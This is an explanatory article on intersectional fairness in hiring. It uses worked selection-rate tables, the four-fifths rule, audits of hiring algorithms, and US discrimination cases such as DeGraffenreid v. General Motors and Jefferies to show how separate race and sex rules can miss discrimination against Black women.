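# Intersectional fairness: why separate rules against race and sex discrimination can fail Black women

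## How two separately fair hiring policies can shut out Black women

Intersectional fairness is the part of discrimination research that deals with people who share a combination of protected attributes. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law or a policy forbids using to discriminate. People who share two or more of them, such as Black women, form an intersectional group. Most rules against discrimination are single-axis, which means they apply to one attribute at a time. An employer or a regulator compares men with women, and then separately compares the races. An employer can do well on both comparisons and still hire no Black women. The field starts from this observation, which goes back to a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors.

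For example, suppose 1,000 people apply to a firm, the four groups below are equally qualified, and the firm hires 200 people.

| Group | Applicants | Hires | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 500 | 90 | 18% |
| White women | 300 | 70 | 23.3% |
| Black men | 150 | 40 | 26.7% |
| Black women | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All men | 650 | 130 | 20% |
| All women | 350 | 70 | 20% |
| All white applicants | 800 | 160 | 20% |
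| All Black applicants | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the firm selects, is 20% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants. This is exact single-axis parity, the most that a single-axis rule can require, even though the firm rejected all 50 Black women.

### Why the totals leave room for this

Suppose the totals that a single-axis rule governs are fixed at 130 men and 70 women, and at 160 white people and 40 Black people. If x of the 200 hires are Black women, then 40 − x are Black men, 70 − x are white women, and 130 − (40 − x), or 90 + x, are white men. The white total is 160 for any x, since (90 + x) + (70 − x) = 160. The four totals don't determine the sizes of the four groups, because both pairs of totals count the same 200 people. The fourth total follows from the other three, which leaves x free.

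The number of Black women hired, x, can be anything from 0 to 40. At x = 10, the firm hires all four groups at 20%: 100 white men, 60 white women, 30 Black men and 10 Black women. If it hires no Black women, it must hire ten more white women, ten more Black men and ten fewer white men to keep the same totals by race and sex. Black women's rate then falls from 20% to zero, while white men's rate falls from 20% to 18%, because their group is ten times as large. At x = 40, the firm hires 40 of the 50 Black women and no Black men, and its hiring rates are still equal by race and by sex.

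Black women are a seventh of the women in this pool and a quarter of the Black applicants, so their hiring rate has a small effect on either group's overall rate. If it falls by 20 percentage points, an increase of 3.3 points for white women keeps the overall rate for women unchanged, and an increase of 6.7 points for Black men does the same for Black applicants. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, object to group averages because good scores for some members of a group can make up for bad scores for others. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named the problem "fairness gerrymandering" and gave the example of an algorithm that accepts only Black men and white women.

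If a firm hires from all four race-and-sex groups at the same rate, its hiring rates are also equal by race and by sex. For example, if each group's rate is 20%, any weighted average of those rates is also 20%. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) state more generally in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* that a decision statistically independent of all the protected attributes jointly is also independent of each one and of every smaller combination. But independence from each attribute separately does not guarantee independence from their combinations.

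### When white men come out ahead

Oddly, white men do worse in the first table than white women and Black men. Under exact parity, this must happen whenever Black women fall below the common rate. White women and Black men must then rise above it to restore the averages for women and for Black applicants, and white men must fall below it to bring the averages for men and for white applicants back down. An employer that favored white men would not produce that pattern. More commonly, white men are hired at the highest rate, every other group trails, and the firm passes a looser test than exact parity. The next table shows this case, with the same pool of applicants but different hires.

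| Group | Applicants | Hires | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 500 | 110 | 22% |
| White women | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Black men | 150 | 31 | 20.7% |
| Black women | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| All men | 650 | 141 | 21.7% |
| All women | 350 | 64 | 18.3% |
| All white applicants | 800 | 170 | 21.3% |
| All Black applicants | 200 | 35 | 17.5% |

The looser test is the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Several US agencies adopted the guidelines in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. Under the rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", a substantial difference in selection that works against a race, sex or ethnic group (EEOC, 2024). A companion document, *Adoption of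 Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (EEOC, 1979), explains how to apply the rule. The employer calculates each group's selection rate, divides it by the highest group's rate, and checks whether any of the resulting impact ratios is below 0.8. The agencies chose the rule as a practical way to direct their attention to serious gaps, not as a legal definition.

In the second table, the impact ratio is 0.84 for women and 0.82 for Black applicants, so the firm passes on both sex and race. For Black women compared with white men, the ratio is 0.36.

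The regulation lets a smaller gap count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers. The exception for smaller gaps would not apply to this firm, because neither its sex gap nor its race gap is statistically significant. On the standard test for comparing two proportions, the test statistic must reach 1.96, and here it is about 1.3 for sex and 1.2 for race. For Black women compared with white men, it is 2.3.

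But the guidelines do not require anyone to make that last comparison. In 1979, the EEOC and its partner agencies said that employers have "no obligation to make comparisons for subgroups", with Black women among the examples. They reasoned that a neutral, objective procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. That may often be true, but the arithmetic does not guarantee it. They added that the "apparent exclusion of a subgroup" may suggest discrimination. This would cover the first firm, which hired no Black women. The second firm hired four, and it is much less clear that an investigator would call that exclusion. By contrast, New York City's 2023 rules for audits of hiring algorithms require impact ratios for intersectional categories as well as for race and sex separately, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes.

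A weaker test than the four-fifths rule requires only that the employer has hired some women and some Black people. One white woman and one Black man would satisfy it. A firm that meets exact parity also meets the four-fifths rule, and a firm that meets the four-fifths rule for both race and sex also passes this weaker test.

A stricter test would not solve the problem, since the first firm passes all three tests with no Black woman on its staff. It would change which other groups have to lose out. Exact parity lets a firm exclude Black women entirely, but only if white men also do badly. The four-fifths rule lets white men have the highest hiring rate. In this pool, if no group does better than white men, the firm can pass on both race and sex while hiring Black women at a tenth of white men's rate. It would do this by hiring Black men at the same rate as white men and white women at about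 92% of that rate. To hire no Black women and still pass, it would have to hire some other group at a higher rate than white men.

Similar patterns appear in real data, though the cases here are not clear examples of Black women in hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of hires, a difference that was not statistically significant. For women aged 46 to 55, the ratio was 0.77. Even a rule that required checks by race and sex together would have missed this disparity, because it involves age and sex.

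*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) examines a model that predicts who passed the bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers. The model wrongly marked some people who had passed as failures. It made this mistake for about 0.6% of women and 1.7% of men, so women did better when compared by sex alone. But the rate was 3.9% for Black women and 1.5% for white men. The average for women therefore hides the higher error rate for Black women, although Black men had the highest rate, at 6.5%.

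Averages over different jobs can hide gaps in the same way. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4 million real applications screened by the algorithms of one vendor, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. Across all jobs, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined each position separately, however, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers compare this to a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, whose overall rates for the two sexes could still match. Their analysis shows what averaging can hide, but it covers race alone and does not measure outcomes for Black women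 specifically.

### Treatment, impact and the double disadvantage

The two hiring tables don't show why the firm hired as it did. US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, as when a manager passes over Black women to keep white women at the front desk and Black men on the loading dock. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, if the firm required five years' experience in a trade that until recently hired white women and Black men but not Black women, it could end up hiring no Black women even if none of its managers were prejudiced.

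Both ideas come under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination. The Supreme Court read disparate impact into it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements screened out Black applicants disproportionately, and neither had much to do with job performance. Congress wrote the theory into the statute in 1991, and a claim now has three steps. The worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. A low impact ratio is therefore not enough to prove disparate impact. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*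 (2022) takes its title from this distinction.

How much of this will last is uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that Title VII promises equal treatment, not equal outcomes, and that liability for outcomes alone pushes employers to protect themselves by making decisions based on race. It would count disparate impact only where it points to probable intent. Former leaders of the agency reply, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell, that the Supreme Court has long treated the two parts of the statute as compatible, and that the opinion relies on one justice's concurrence, which no other justice joined. The EEOC has also moved to rescind the guidelines, and its agenda projected final action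 in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review. Disparate-impact liability would remain even without the guidelines, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out.

The claim that Black women face a double disadvantage can mean that the penalties for race and sex add or that they multiply. Suppose a firm hires white men at a rate of 10%, and both white women and Black men at 8%, so that being a woman or being Black lowers the rate by two percentage points. If the penalties add, the rate for Black women is 10 − 2 − 2, or 6%. If they multiply, each cuts the rate by a fifth, and the rate for Black women is 10 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 6.4%. Black women do worst in both cases, even though neither calculation includes a penalty specific to them.

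An interaction is a combined effect that differs from what the separate effects predict. It can be larger or smaller than predicted, and whether it exists can depend on whether the prediction adds the separate effects or multiplies them. For example, a rate of 6.2% for Black women would be slightly better than the additive prediction and slightly worse than the multiplicative one.

Both hiring tables contain large interactions. In the first, white women and Black men are hired at higher rates than white men, so the predicted rate for Black women is about a third, but the actual rate is zero. In the second, the rates for the other three groups predict a little under 19% for Black women by either method, or about nine hires, but the firm hired four.

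Single-axis tests can miss a serious gap even when race and sex do not interact. Suppose the firm hires 50 white men (10%), 24 white women (8%), 12 Black men (8%) and 3 Black women (6%) from the same 1,000 applicants. The impact ratio is 0.81 for sex and 0.81 for race, so the firm passes both tests, yet it hires Black women at 60% of white men's rate. Each penalty alone is just within the rule's tolerance, but the two combined exceed it. There is therefore reason to check Black women's hiring rate separately even without proof that they face an additional penalty beyond those for race and sex.

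If the race and sex penalties don't interact, ordinary race and sex rules, strictly applied, would be enough to protect Black women. An employer that hires at exactly equal rates by race and by sex must then have brought both penalties to zero, so it hires Black women at the same rate as everyone else. If the penalties do interact, those rules may not be enough, as happened at the first firm.

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what should be done. Some would keep race and sex as separate claims and enforce each properly. Others want the law to protect Black women as a group in their own right, or want employers to set hiring targets by race and sex together. Computer scientists have proposed algorithms that check a very large number of subgroups for unfair treatment. Some people reject group categories and would judge each applicant as an individual, while others argue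 that better categories leave the causes in place, so the institution itself has to change. They disagree partly about values, above all whether fairness depends on how an employer treats each person or on how groups fare. But much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can address: whether Black women face a distinct penalty from human employers, whether AI systems impose one, whether anyone can measure outcomes reliably for a group of 50 applicants, and how finely applicants should be divided into groups.

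## The case for keeping race and sex as separate claims

The lawsuit against General Motors is the standard example of what separate race and sex rules miss, but it also produced the best-known argument for them. Five Black women sued in 1975 over layoffs at the company's St. Louis plant. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div.* (1976), Judge Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri held that they could sue for race discrimination or for sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". A year later, an appeals court upheld much of the result without endorsing that reasoning.

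### The plant and the layoffs

The Eighth Circuit's opinion in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Division, St. Louis* (1977) gives the fullest account of the facts. Before 1970, the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. GM conceded that until May 1, 1970 it kept all women off the assembly line, except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours without disrupting production. It explained that state law prohibited women from working more than nine hours a day or around moving machinery, and that its own height and weight limits may also have reduced the number of women. Some women worked in the cushion room, which produced car seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. The nine-hour law can't explain the absence of Black women there, since GM employed other women in that room despite the law.

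GM hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973, it employed 155 Black women among about 8,500 workers, or 1.8%. According to statistics the court noted, Black women made up nearly 22% of the population of metropolitan St. Louis. After a recession began, GM cut about a quarter of the plant's workforce in January 1974, from 8,561 workers to 6,378. Its contract with the United Automobile Workers required it to lay off the newest workers first, and the cut reached people hired after May 24, 1968. They included every Black woman in production, though the janitor kept her job.

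Seniority had similar effects elsewhere. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Last Hired, First Fired* (1977) reported that the layoffs of 1974 and 1975 fell disproportionately on women and minority workers, generally because employers had hired many of them only recently.

The five plaintiffs sued GM and the union. They said they would have applied in the mid-1960s if GM had not discriminated, and they wanted seniority dating from then.

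| Plaintiff | Year she says she would have applied | When she did apply | When GM first hired her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emma DeGraffenreid | 1965 | 1968 and June 1973 | June 12, 1973 |
| Brenda Hines | 1965 | May 1971 and May 1973 | June 1, 1973 |
| Alberta Chapman | 1965 | May 1971 and June 1973 | June 12, 1973 |
| Brenda Hollis | 1966 | November 1970 and May 1973 | December 7, 1970 |
| Patricia Bell | 1967 | November 1970 | December 7, 1970 |

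Every date in the second column is before the May 1968 cutoff, so all five would have kept their jobs through the layoffs if their seniority had started on those dates.

Later accounts differ from this record. The law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, wrote that evidence at trial showed GM did not hire Black women before 1964. But Wangelin decided the case without a trial, on written submissions and legal argument, and the near-total exclusion lasted until 1970. Title VII took effect in July 1965, so it would not have covered any of the exclusion if GM had changed its policy in 1964. On the appeal record, GM continued the exclusion for almost five years after the statute took effect, so Crenshaw's dates make the company look better than it was.

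In a popular retelling, the Women's History Network departs further from the record by claiming that GM did not discriminate against white women or Black men, and that the plaintiffs therefore had no case. But GM admitted that it had kept women of every race off most of the line, and Wangelin found that the plaintiffs had stated a claim of race discrimination. Black workers at the same plant had already brought a race suit, *Mosley v. General Motors*, and Crenshaw notes that they won part of it in 1980. GM had a poor record on race and on sex, and a worse one on the two combined, so the plant was unlike the first hiring table, in which the firm hires women and Black people at the same rates as everyone else.

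### The judge's reasons in 1976

Judge Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled for GM on the sex claim as a matter of law. He cited the state law on women's work, the women GM had hired for years before 1964, and a January 1973 consent decree (a court-approved settlement) between GM and the EEOC about hiring women. He dismissed the race claim without prejudice, which left the women free to bring it again, and suggested that they join *Mosley*. Their lawyers objected that *Mosley* was about race alone, while their clients were suing as Black women. Wangelin answered that neither the lawyers nor he had found a decision treating Black women as a separate protected class.

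His ruling on sex is hard to defend because he treated the hiring of some women as proof that the seniority system did not carry forward any discrimination against women. An employer that employed a few white women could pass that test however it treated everyone else.

The better argument against combined claims doesn't depend on the facts at GM. Title VII forbids discrimination because of "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Congress listed these grounds separately, and Judge Wangelin found nothing in the legislative history to suggest that it also meant to create a class of Black women with greater standing than, for example, a Black man. If so, a court that recognizes the combined class is amending the statute. It is also changing employers' duties after the fact, since a firm could treat the races equally and the sexes equally, as the statute seems to require, and still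 lose. Wangelin said that combining the claims would create a "super-remedy", meaning relief beyond what the drafters intended.

Wangelin also saw no natural limit to the number of combined groups the law might have to protect. The five grounds give 26 combinations of two or more, even without counting the particular races, religions and nationalities within them. Two sexes, five races and six religions make 60 groups, and ten national origins raise that to 600. He wrote that classes defined only by "permutation and combination" would open "the hackneyed Pandora's box". This is a serious worry for employers. With 600 groups to compare, almost any large firm will have a bad record on some of them by chance, and it can't know in advance which ones a court will ask about.

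The "super-remedy" point is weaker than it sounds. The plaintiffs wanted backdated seniority, which courts could also award to victims of ordinary race discrimination. A combined claim would have changed what the women had to prove, but not the remedy. It would have given them greater standing than a Black man only if he could not bring a combined claim too, and the law can allow both.

### Why single-axis rules are easier to use

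Another argument for separate claims, which Wangelin did not make, is practical. A personnel manager who has to compare men with women, and each race with the others, knows what the law requires and can make the comparisons using the counts already needed for the four-fifths rule. The EEOC took much the same view in 1979 when it told employers they need not compare subgroups.

Separate claims also draw on larger samples. Suppose each of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier pool has a 20% chance of selection. The typical chance variation in the selection rate (one standard deviation) is 2.1 percentage points for the 350 women, 2.8 points for the 200 Black applicants, and 5.7 points for the 50 Black women. A gap that would be strong evidence of discrimination against women in general could easily be luck among Black women alone.

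*Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), which Crenshaw recounts, shows how this can hurt a plaintiff. Moore, a Black woman, alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions to supervisory and upper-level craft jobs. In 1979, men held 98.2% of the jobs in the top five labor grades. But the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, agreed that Moore should not represent all the women at the company, because she had complained to the EEOC only as a Black woman. That left her with statistics on Black women, which involved very small numbers. Promoting two Black women to supervisor would have brought them up to their expected share, so the court would not infer a disparate impact.

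Crenshaw presents Moore's case as a failure of the law to recognize Black women's claims. The case also shows the risk of relying on combined claims alone, since the statistics on all women would have made Moore's position much stronger. She needed the right to use both kinds of claim. The practical argument is therefore a good reason to keep single-axis claims available to Black women, but not a reason to forbid combined ones.

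Small samples were not the problem at GM, because one Black woman in a plant of that size can be interpreted without a significance test. GM's later hiring in St. Louis gives the single-axis view better support. GM hired no Black women in 1972. In January 1973 it agreed to the decree on hiring women, which dealt with sex alone as far as the opinions describe it. That year it hired 137 of the 155 Black women it had by the end of the year. Neither court said that the decree caused this, and the plant may just have been hiring heavily. But it is quite possible that a remedy for sex discrimination did more to get Black women into the plant than anything else before the layoffs.

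### The appeal and the protection for seniority

On appeal, the plaintiffs argued that they could sue on behalf of Black women only, and that the small number of Black women at the plant was enough to establish an initial case. Judge Bright, writing for the Eighth Circuit, responded in one sentence: "We do not subscribe entirely to the district court's reasoning". The court did not say which part it rejected, or whether Title VII protects Black women as a group. Later courts could therefore still cite Judge Wangelin's district court opinion. One later case that refers to the Eighth Circuit decision, *Prince v. Commissioner*, lists Wangelin's ruling as authority on the opposing side.

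The appeals court could avoid the question because two Supreme Court decisions settled the Title VII claims on other grounds. The law had looked more promising for the women when they sued. At that time, several appeals courts held that a seniority system violates Title VII if it perpetuates past racial discrimination, as the Fourth Circuit did in *United States v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1973). The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view on May 31, 1977, in *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States*.

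*Teamsters* concerned a trucking company that had kept Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its best jobs, as long-distance drivers. In 1971, 8 of its 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black. A city driver who transferred to long-distance work lost all his competitive seniority, so workers whom the company had once excluded could never catch up. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that this rule tended to prolong the effects of past discrimination and would ordinarily look unlawful under *Griggs*. But section 703(h) of Title VII lets an employer treat workers differently under a "bona fide" seniority system as long as the differences do not result from an intention to discriminate. While Congress was debating the bill, critics said that it would destroy existing seniority rights. Its supporters assured them that it would not, even where an employer had discriminated in the past.

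The EEOC's compliance manual still treats seniority systems as an exception under section 703(h). According to its *Section 616 Seniority Systems*, other neutral practices that perpetuate past discrimination will usually violate Title VII.

The protection has limits. The justices found the trucking company's system bona fide because it applied equally to all races, followed the industry's normal practice in separating the two kinds of driver, and was neither created nor maintained for a discriminatory purpose. A system that an employer and a union designed to keep Black workers down would not be protected. And a worker whom an employer illegally rejected after July 1965 could still get backdated seniority, because that remedies the rejection without changing the system. Even someone who never applied could get it, if she proved that she would have applied but for the discrimination. The justices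 compared such people to workers who turn away after seeing a "Whites Only" sign on the hiring-office door. This part of *Teamsters* helped the St. Louis plaintiffs, since Wangelin had dismissed their statements about not applying as "conclusory allegations".

The second decision, *United Air Lines v. Evans*, removed that help. United had forced Evans, a flight attendant, to resign in 1968 because she married. It rehired her in 1972 without credit for her earlier service, and she filed a charge with the EEOC in 1973. The Supreme Court held that she had filed too late. If nobody files a charge in time, the employer may treat its past discrimination as lawful, and a neutral seniority system may continue to reflect it.

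The Eighth Circuit applied this directly. Anything GM had done to keep the five women out ended when it hired them, and they had 180 days from then to file a charge (90 days under the rule in force before 1972). The last was hired on June 12, 1973, so her deadline passed in early December, about five weeks before the layoffs. The first charge reached the EEOC on August 28, 1974. To meet the deadline, a woman would have had to file a complaint against her new employer about jobs she had missed in the 1960s, before her lack of seniority had harmed her.

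Only the claim under section 1981 survived. This post-Civil War civil rights law also forbids race discrimination in employment, and in Missouri it allowed five years to sue. The Eighth Circuit held that Wangelin should not have dismissed the claim for the sake of judicial economy, and sent it back. But section 1981 does not cover sex, so five women who had insisted on suing as Black women were left with a claim about race. Even that claim was unlikely to restore their seniority. In *Johnson v. Ryder Truck Lines Inc*, the Fourth Circuit held after *Teamsters* that Black employees could not use section 1981 to get seniority relief that Title VII denied them. The race suit that Wangelin had recommended, *Mosley v. General Motors Corp*, would not have helped much either. In 1980, the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled on race discrimination and retaliation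 in that case, but according to Crenshaw he did not consider the seniority system.

If Wangelin had accepted the combined claim in 1976, the plaintiffs would probably still have lost on appeal. A charge of discrimination against Black women has the same deadline as a charge of discrimination against women, and section 703(h) protects a neutral seniority system from both. The plaintiffs lost their jobs under a seniority rule that prolonged the effects of earlier exclusion, and recognizing Black women as a protected group would not have changed that rule. The combined claim would have mattered more in a different suit, such as one by a Black woman who applied for the cushion room in 1969, was turned away, and filed her charge on time. She would still have faced Wangelin's reasoning, but not the seniority defense.

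### White men's claims are combined too

Crenshaw replied to that reasoning by pointing to white men. In a typical reverse-discrimination suit, a white man complains that an employer favors women and minorities over him. Under Wangelin's rule, he should lose, because his complaint is about being both white and male. He can't prove race discrimination if the employer is not holding back white women, or sex discrimination if it is not holding back Black men. Yet Crenshaw knew of no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim on the ground that Congress did not intend to protect compound classes. She thought judges take white men as the norm and so do not notice that they are a combination, whereas Black women differ from that norm in two ways and look like a special case.

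Her evidence, that no such case had come to light by 1989, is suggestive but not a systematic count. Another case shows how differently a court could see white men's suits. On April 20, 1976, two weeks before Wangelin's ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of two white men, McDonald and Laird, who were suing a trucking company for race discrimination. Their lawyer said the case was like the many others pending, except that his clients were white. The two men sued over race alone, however, so this is not an example of a court accepting a combined claim.

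Defenders of separate claims have a good answer to Crenshaw. A white man who loses out under a plan favoring women and minorities can bring an ordinary sex claim, arguing that he would have got the job if he had been a woman, and an ordinary race claim, arguing that he would have got it if he had been Black. He doesn't need a third claim that combines the two.

But Black women can argue in the same way. A Black woman whom GM kept out of the cushion room could say that it would have taken her if she had been white. To test that, a court would have to compare Black women with white women. If GM kept her off the assembly line, she could say that it would have taken her if she had been a man, and the court would have to compare Black women with Black men. Wangelin made neither comparison when he counted GM's hiring of women in its favor without asking which women it had hired. Separate claims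 can protect Black women if judges make these comparisons, although a judge who does so has already accepted much of what the plaintiffs asked for. By 1980 another appeals court, in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association*, had accepted that Title VII protects Black women as a group.

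## The case for protecting Black women as a group in law

An employer accused of excluding Black women can answer the sex claim by pointing to the white women on its staff, and the race claim by pointing to the Black men. Advocates of protecting Black women as a group in law want to take that defense away. A federal appeals court did so in *Jefferies* in 1980. Crenshaw gave a fuller argument in 1989 and explained why judges kept getting such cases wrong.

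### Crenshaw's argument

A white woman who loses a promotion to a man can claim that her employer discriminates against women without mentioning her race, because her race did her no harm. Crenshaw thinks judges came to treat this as the standard sex discrimination claim, and took their idea of race discrimination from Black men and better-off Black people. A Black woman can then win if her employer mistreats her in the same way as white women or Black men, but if it does something to her that it does to neither group, her claim fits neither idea of discrimination.

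Judge Wangelin's ruling against the GM workers fits this account because he let the hiring of white women defeat a claim by Black women. In Crenshaw's other two cases, judges refused to let Black women represent a larger group.

In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, Inc.*, the Ninth Circuit would not let Tommie Moore represent all the women at the company, so she had to rely on the small numbers for Black women alone. According to Crenshaw, between 1976 and 1979 white men held 70% to 77% of first-level supervisory jobs at Hughes, Black men 9% to 11%, white women 2% to 3%, and Black women 0% to 2%. No Black women were in the top five labor grades.

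The judges also wanted proof that qualified Black women were available. For the upper-level labor jobs, they noted that Black women made up only 0.2% of people in comparable work in the Los Angeles area. That is a poor benchmark if other employers were also keeping Black women out, because each employer's record would then look normal.

Crenshaw objects mainly to the ruling on whom Moore could represent. The judges doubted that a Black woman who mentioned her race could speak for white women. Crenshaw replies that a white woman who doesn't mention her race may be no better placed to speak for Black women, even though her claim looks more general.

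In *Payne v. Travenol Laboratories, Inc* (1982), the Fifth Circuit upheld a ruling that kept Black women from representing Black men. Two Black women and a Black man had sued over race discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant, and the man withdrew before trial for religious reasons. The trial court then restricted the class to Black women because it thought their interests conflicted with those of Black men. It found extensive race discrimination but awarded back pay and seniority only to the women. According to Crenshaw, a dissenting judge pointed out that the women's lawyers had just proved discrimination against Black men, which seems a fair test of whether the women could represent them. One passage in *Payne v. Travenol Laboratories, Inc* also contains the objection that the trial court heard no evidence of actual antagonism between the men and the women.

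In *Payne*, the Black women won and the Black men went without a remedy, which makes it an odd case for Crenshaw's purposes. She uses it to show the choice that Black women face when they sue. They can allege sex discrimination and risk losing the right to represent Black men, or they can leave out that part of their complaint and keep the larger group. She thinks this helps explain why many people in the Black community see any separate mention of Black women's interests as divisive.

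Crenshaw objects when a court treats Black women as the same as white women, as in the GM case, and also when a court treats them as too different, as in the Hughes case. She admits that these objections seem inconsistent. She answers by comparing discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where a car from any direction can cause an accident, as can several cars together. A Black woman may suffer the same sex discrimination as white women, the same race discrimination as Black men, both at once, or discrimination aimed at Black women in particular. Only the last requires a statistical interaction between race and sex. Crenshaw compares a court that insists on knowing which kind occurred to someone who won't call an ambulance until the responsible driver has been identified.

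This is a good answer, because a plaintiff can make a combined claim and ordinary claims in the alternative. It is less clear how common the problem was. Crenshaw discusses three cases, calls her review cursory, and acknowledges in a footnote that other courts had already accepted that Title VII protects Black women. The most important of those decisions was *Jefferies*.

### The ruling in Jefferies

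Dafro Jefferies worked for a nonprofit agency in Harris County, Texas, from 1967 to 1974. She was a union steward who filed many grievances, and from 1970 she applied for several promotions without success. In April 1974 the agency advertised two field representative jobs that a white woman and a Black man had held. Jefferies applied immediately. The same day, she saw a form showing that the agency had already chosen Eddie Jones, a Black man, as acting field representative. She copied the form and sent it to a board member. The agency fired her for distributing confidential records.

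The trial court rejected Jefferies's race claim because Jones was Black. It rejected her sex claim partly because women held 16 of the agency's 36 supervisory jobs (44%), though they made up 60% to 70% of the staff. It did not consider whether the agency discriminated against Black women, although Jefferies testified, without contradiction, that every job she had sought went to a man or a non-Black woman.

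In the Fifth Circuit's *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), two of the three judges held that the trial court should have considered the plaintiff's claim that her employer had discriminated against her as a Black woman. They read the word "or" in Title VII's list of forbidden grounds to mean any or all of them. They also noted that the House of Representatives had rejected an amendment that would have put "solely" before "sex". If sex need not be the only reason for a decision, Title VII still covers an employer that acts on sex and race together.

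Judge Randall wrote the court's opinion but explained in a footnote why she disagreed with this part of it. She thought the vote on "solely" offered little support because the amendment's purpose was unclear from the record of the debate. It may have concerned employers that use some secondary characteristic to disadvantage women, rather than combinations of race and sex. She would have sent the question back to the trial court, which had made no findings on it. Jefferies had cited no authority for a combined claim, the employer had not filed a brief, and the judges knew of only one decision on the point, Wangelin's.

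Much of the disagreement between Wangelin and the *Jefferies* majority is about what a judge should do when Congress is silent. Wangelin refused to protect Black women as a class because he found no sign that Congress meant to, while the majority protected them because it found no clear sign that Congress meant to leave them out. The majority's approach fits the statute better, because Title VII forbids discrimination against "any individual", and an employer that rejects a woman for being a Black woman has acted on both her race and her sex.

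The majority also relied on the "sex-plus" cases, in which an employer mistreats only those women who have some further characteristic. *Diversity and Discrimination* (Kotkin, 2009) traces the history of the first such case, *Phillips v. Martin Marietta*. The company refused to consider women with preschool-age children for a trainee job but would hire men who had them. Women made up 70% to 75% of the applicants and 75% to 80% of the hires, and the Fifth Circuit found no sex discrimination. Judge Brown objected that an employer could then get around the statute by adding almost any second condition for women, such as a minimum weight of 175 pounds. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1971.

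The judges in *Jefferies* reasoned that if an employer may not single out women with young children, it may not single out Black women either, since race is itself a forbidden ground. That is persuasive as far as it goes. *Phillips* establishes that treating women well on average does not excuse treating some of them badly, as in the first hiring table. But Martin Marietta, the employer in *Phillips*, had an open policy, so no one had to prove that it was turning mothers away. Jefferies had to prove discrimination from her employer's promotion record. Kotkin argues that the court borrowed the sex-plus idea without noticing this difference, and so gave Black women a right without much guidance on how to prove a violation.

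The Fifth Circuit did settle whom a Black woman can compare herself with to prove discrimination. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court had set out steps for cases without direct evidence of bias. A rejected applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, and that the employer turned her down and kept looking. The employer then gives a lawful reason for its decision. She can still win by showing that this reason is a pretext, often by comparing herself with people outside her group whom the employer treated better. The Fifth Circuit held that Black men and white women both count as outside a Black woman's group. The agency could no longer use Jones's race as a defense to the combined claim, and Jefferies could use his promotion as a comparison. The court said that an employer's fair treatment of Black men and white women "is irrelevant"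 to whether it discriminated against a Black woman.

Calling an employer's fair treatment of white women "irrelevant" to a Black woman's claim is logically too strong. In a later case, the Ninth Circuit left open whether a plaintiff might use evidence of bias against white women, even though the employer could not use evidence that it treated them well. But if bias against white women makes bias against Black women more likely, then fair treatment of white women must make it at least slightly less likely. The rule is easier to defend as a way to stop judges from giving this evidence too much weight, as the trial judge in *Jefferies* did by ending the inquiry after seeing that many supervisors were women.

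Jefferies still lost her case after the ruling. Her ordinary sex claim had also survived the appeal, because the trial court had never compared her qualifications with Jones's. When the court compared them, it believed the agency's evidence that Jones was better qualified, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that finding in 1982.

### How many attributes can a claim combine?

Other authorities later accepted the principle. Kotkin notes that the Supreme Court quoted *Jefferies* with approval in 1999, though only in passing. In 2006 the EEOC told its staff that Title VII protects Black women even where the employer does not discriminate against white women or Black men. This goes further than the agencies' 1979 guidance on the four-fifths rule, but the two are compatible, because an employer may have no duty to calculate a separate selection rate for Black women and still be liable for rejecting one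 because she is a Black woman.

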